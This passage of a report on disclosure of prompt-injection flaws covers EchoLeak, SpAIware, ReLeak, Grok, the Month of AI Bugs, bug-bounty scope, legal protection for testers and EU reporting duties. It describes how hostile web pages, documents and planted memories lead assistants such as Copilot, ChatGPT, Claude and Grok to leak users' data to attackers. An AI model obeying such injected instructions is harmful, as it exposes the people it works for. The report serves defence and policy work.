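EchoLeak is the best documented of the slower cases. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which was on the "(very) high side". Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May, so it took closer to four months, and publication came at the end of the fifth. Gruss said that the flaw was new and that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered related problems in May. Aim did not publish until the repair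 was complete, so attackers did not learn of the flaw from Aim, but customers unknowingly used a vulnerable product in the meantime.

The SpAIware case moved slowly for a different reason. OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report, which covered only planted memories, as a model safety issue. It accepted his second, which attacked memory in much the same way but included proof that data could be stolen.

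Nassi and colleagues waited over two months longer than the 90 days Google had asked for.

Of the three ReLeak flaws, Microsoft repaired the conventional one, in the sandbox, fastest. Faisal gives the range of reporting dates and the three repair dates, which AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) also lists. Depending on when Cato reported each flaw, the sandbox repair took four to seven weeks and the other two took about 12 to 16 weeks. The sandbox flaw had the highest published severity score, so Microsoft may have given it priority. Cato published its findings 18 days after the last repair. Two of the three CVE records were still marked "reserved", so companies that relied on the catalogue could not find details of those two flaws there.

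#### The Grok case

The flaw in Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, became public before any known fix. Adversa AI, a security company, found that when a user asked for a summary, a web page could make Grok reveal the user's name, approximate location and prompts from the current conversation. According to Cyber Security News, Adversa reported this to xAI and its HackerOne programme on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August.

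Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* reports that the attack still worked on 19 August, and Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) found it still working when the article appeared the next day. Adversa had waited 11 weeks before publishing, longer than CERT/CC's usual 45 days but slightly less than Project Zero's 90. Publication gave users a reason to avoid asking Grok to read unfamiliar pages, but it also alerted attackers to a flaw they could look for.

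Varonis made the opposite choice in the same week, having waited about eight months for Microsoft to fix CoSnitch, far beyond either deadline. Microsoft's users were exposed for longer than Grok's had been by then, but without a public description of the attack. Nobody can tell which choice did less harm without knowing whether anyone else had found the flaws.

#### A selected sample

An average repair time calculated from this table would be misleading, because the table contains only cases that somebody found, chose to publish and described with dates. A finder may drop a report that the vendor rejects, and some bounty rules forbid publication until the vendor agrees. Researchers also prefer famous products, where a discovery attracts more attention. Vendors' internal teams find flaws that never become public.

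The table could be biased in either direction. Well-known companies with large security teams may repair flaws faster than small start-ups, which would make the table look too favourable. Finders may also be more willing to write about a slow or unpleasant experience than a routine repair, which would have the opposite effect.

A related problem is that anyone who counts every entry in an incident monitor like the OECD's as an attack on real people will overestimate the number of attacks. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an AI-generated entry in that monitor, links Grok directly to harm and includes passwords among the stolen data. Gridinsoft describes the same event as a controlled demonstration, not a confirmed breach, and does not list passwords among the leaked data.

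### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published a long series of flaws, mostly in assistants that write and run code. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, covering products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, GitHub and several smaller companies. In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), Rehberger reports finding flaws in every coding agent he reviewed, which is more useful evidence than flaws in a few agents selected afterwards. He still chose which agents to review, and doesn't say how long he spent on each.

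Rehberger had reported the flaws to the vendors beforehand. Many fixed them quickly, some within days. Others ignored the reports for months, and a few stopped answering. He thought that some vendors did not know how to handle prompt injection but kept adding riskier functions.

The series also shows that flaws recur across vendors. Almost a year after OpenAI repaired SpAIware, the programming assistant Windsurf had a flaw that let planted memories leak data. Three posts about Amp, Amazon Q and Google's Jules describe a weakness they share in how they read text. Publishing a flaw in one product evidently does not ensure that other developers check for it, although Aim hoped that publishing EchoLeak would have that effect.

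Embrace The Red's project website, *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), gives accountability as a reason for publishing cases where vendors had not responded. Willison supported the project and, in *The Summer of Johann* (2025), called it a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how widespread the problem was. The argument for publishing is strongest when a vendor has stopped replying, because waiting longer protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw. But publishing to put pressure on the vendor exposes current users to a higher risk, and many of them will never read the warning.

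### Vulnerability or expected behaviour

Much of the delay in these cases comes from disagreement over what counts as a security flaw. A vendor may say that its model responded to text, as models do, and that no line of code is wrong. If every misleading document that affects an answer counted as a vulnerability, the vendor would have an unlimited number of them and no way to close the reports.

xAI took a view of this kind before the 2026 case. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes Rehberger's account of an earlier set of reports. Rehberger answered the company's questions about injection and severity for several weeks, but xAI closed everything as "Informational", a label for reports that a vendor does not consider a flaw needing repair. He then published them.

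Even a vendor that accepts data theft as a vulnerability can apply its rules inconsistently. In October 2025 Rehberger reported that a hostile document could make Claude send a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. The report was closed within about an hour as a model safety matter. Five days later Anthropic told him that its security programme covered such thefts and that closing the report had been a mistake.

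The disagreement is easier to manage if the vendor looks at the effect of the injected text rather than the text itself. A model that writes a rude poem because of instructions in a web page has malfunctioned, but nobody has gained access to anything. If the instructions make it send the reader's mail to the page's author, an outsider has obtained data they had no right to see, which is a security failure under any ordinary definition. The vendor can often prevent this in software even if it can't make the model reliable.

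This test works less well for planted memories. In the attack Rehberger reported in May 2024, no data left ChatGPT, so OpenAI could regard the effect as a wrong answer. But the same ability to write to memory was one of the two parts of the surveillance attack a month later, and it remained after the fix. Vendors would do better to treat any lasting change an outsider makes without the user's consent as a vulnerability too, and to rate it less severe when it can't leak data.

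### What bug bounties cover

A vendor's scope rules determine which reports it will accept and pay for. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods compared the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic articles. They found that 36% of the vendors had no established process for outsiders to report flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Policies most consistently accepted flaws in data access and authorisation, and most often excluded jailbreaks and invented answers.

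Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into 46 that actively clarified their position on AI flaws, 115 that did not mention them and 103 that restricted what they would accept. When a vendor's policy doesn't mention AI flaws, someone who finds an injection that steals mail can't tell whether it is in scope, because the theft looks like a data access flaw but the method resembles the jailbreaks that many vendors exclude.

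The largest vendors have become more explicit about how they treat prompt injection. In October 2025, Google opened a bounty for AI products that covers attacks which steal a user's data or make a product take harmful actions on the user's account. It excludes jailbreaks and injections that affect only the person typing. Microsoft's severity guide for AI flaws likewise grades an injection by its result, and its highest rating is for stealing another user's data without requiring a click.

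OpenAI's original bounty excluded problems with what its models say. In March 2026 the company added a separate safety bounty that covers hijacked agents and stolen data, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check and discourages people from submitting attacks that worked only by chance. But it is too high as a measure of danger, because an attack that works one time in twenty can still harm many people if enough assistants read the hostile message.

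Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued for much wider rules in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025). They use the word "flaw" for behaviour that violates a system's safety or security policies, including unwritten ones, so it doesn't matter whether a report belongs to the security team or the safety team. They propose a standard form for reports, broad disclosure programmes that protect good-faith testers, and a shared centre that passes reports to every affected company. The form would record the version of the system, how severe the flaw is and how common it might be, which would help with attacks that work only some of the time.

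A shared centre would be particularly useful for prompt injection because people who find flaws would not have to guess which products are vulnerable and contact dozens of companies. The centre would hold a collection of working attacks, so it would need excellent security and rules about who could see what.

The main objection to a wider scope is the workload. A reporting programme that accepts any undesirable behaviour will receive many complaints about ordinary mistakes, and language models make it easy to write plausible but worthless reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after receiving a large number of such reports. A company can accept many kinds of report and pay for only some of them, but it still has to employ people to read them.

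### Legal protection for testers

Researchers can usually test ordinary software on their own computers, but a hosted assistant runs on the vendor's. Testing the real product without the vendor's permission may break laws against computer misuse. It may also breach the terms of service, which often prohibit attempts to get around a product's protections.

Most large vendors promise not to sue researchers or report them to the authorities if they act in good faith and follow the vendor's disclosure rules. This promise, called a safe harbour, usually covers only work within the programme's scope. If a vendor does not count an injection as a security flaw, the report may fall outside that scope, leaving the tester without a reward or clear legal protection.

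In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main computer crime statute. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the ban on circumventing technical protections for researchers who test AI systems for bias and other untrustworthy behaviour. It concluded that many of the obstacles researchers described had other causes, such as companies' control over accounts.

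That control is a more common problem than prosecution. In an earlier paper, from March 2024, Longpre and colleagues pointed out that vendors can suspend the accounts of researchers whose tests look like abuse. They proposed a technical safe harbour in addition to the legal one, under which vendors would not suspend good-faith testers, or would at least let them appeal. Even without a legal threat, one suspension can end an academic's months-long study of an assistant.

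Vendors reasonably worry that an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. Clear rules of conduct make the two easier to tell apart. Researchers can limit their attacks to accounts they own or have permission to use, stop once they have proved the flaw, and delete any data that belongs to others. The first rule is harder to follow with a shared calendar or mailbox, which may contain other people's data even when the account owner has agreed to the test.

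### How much detail to publish

After a vendor fixes a flaw, the finder must decide whether to publish the exact hostile text. Rehberger usually does. He showed the text behind SpAIware along with a video, and his blog's motto is "learn the hacks, stop the attacks". Publication lets other researchers check the claim and developers test their own products. It also makes an attack harder for a vendor to dismiss as theoretical, the word Google used about the Gemini study.

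Secrecy also deprives defenders of examples for training classifiers. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues released all 208,095 different attacks from their email contest. The contest put no real mailboxes at risk, but the published attacks could still give attackers ideas for targeting real ones.

The argument for withholding an injection's text is that a fix protects one product, while the same words may work on others, as they often did in Gray Swan's competition. Publishing a typical software flaw after the fix mainly endangers people who have not installed the update, but publishing an injection may endanger users of products whose makers have never heard of the flaw.

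Dziemian and colleagues therefore withheld most of the competition's successful attacks. They published the test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on the open Qwen model but not on any closed model. Each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received the full set.

This is a sensible compromise for a collection of thousands of working attacks, but it favours organisations that already have a relationship with Gray Swan. A small company that builds a mail assistant on one of the affected models does not get the data, although its customers face the same attacks. Independent researchers can repeat the method but cannot check most of the results. Giving other qualified developers controlled access would reduce both problems, but it would also create more opportunities for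 a leak.

Withholding the text may also protect users for less time than before. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who found that AI agents could work out how to exploit a flaw from little more than a rumour about it. The developer was writing about open-source software, where an agent can read the code and find the mistake. Agents can't read Copilot's code, but Cato's found new routes by repeatedly testing the live product. Even a vague announcement could therefore help attackers before a fix is ready, which is a reason to avoid hints during the private period and keep it short.

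The exact text matters little to most users and administrators, who need to know which product had the flaw, what the assistant had to read, what data could leave, when the vendor fixed it and how to check whether they were affected. Vendors often leave out the last of these. In its notices on EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything, which was true of the repair but didn't help a company that wanted to search its own records.

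### Reporting duties in the European Union

Coordinated disclosure is voluntary, but since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some flaws to the authorities. The duty applies to software and connected devices on the EU market, including products that were already on sale. It begins when the manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product:

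- Within 24 hours, it must send an early warning.
- Within 72 hours, it must describe the product, the vulnerability and any measures taken.
- Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it must send a final report.

The reports go through a single platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do. Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

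The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include prompt injection. A vendor could not avoid the reporting duty just by calling the model's behaviour expected. But a flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Under the Act's introductory text, flaws found through good-faith testing do not have to be reported. On the public evidence, none of the cases in the table would have triggered the duty to report an exploited vulnerability, even if that duty had applied at the time.

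#### How far the Act reaches hosted assistants

The Act regulates products, not online services in general. A product includes "remote data processing" that it needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed or is responsible for that processing. The ChatGPT phone app is software on the market and can't answer anything without OpenAI's servers, so those servers are probably part of the product under the Act. The same reasoning should cover Copilot when it is a function of Word or Outlook installed on a computer.

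The Act generally leaves assistants that exist only as websites to the NIS2 Directive, an EU law on the security of important organisations and services, including cloud computing providers. That directive requires reports of significant incidents but not of every exploited vulnerability. Most popular assistants have both an app and a website running on the same servers, so this reporting gap is smaller in practice than in the legal text. A start-up that sells a web-only mail assistant could still fall outside the Act, and perhaps outside the directive too if it is small enough.

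Data protection law covers some of the remaining cases. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If an employer's AI assistant leaks staff email, the employer is usually the one that must report it. The vendor, which processes the email on the employer's behalf, must tell the employer without undue delay. Both duties apply to personal data whether the assistant is an app or a website.

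None of these reporting duties would have forced xAI to repair Grok in the summer of 2026. The Act's requirements to fix vulnerabilities without delay and to have a policy on coordinated disclosure apply only from 11 December 2027. Until then, a vendor that knows of a flaw but has no evidence of exploitation can leave it unfixed and ignore the finder's messages without breaching the Act. The reporting duty also does little about thefts that nobody notices, because the 24-hour period starts only when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation.
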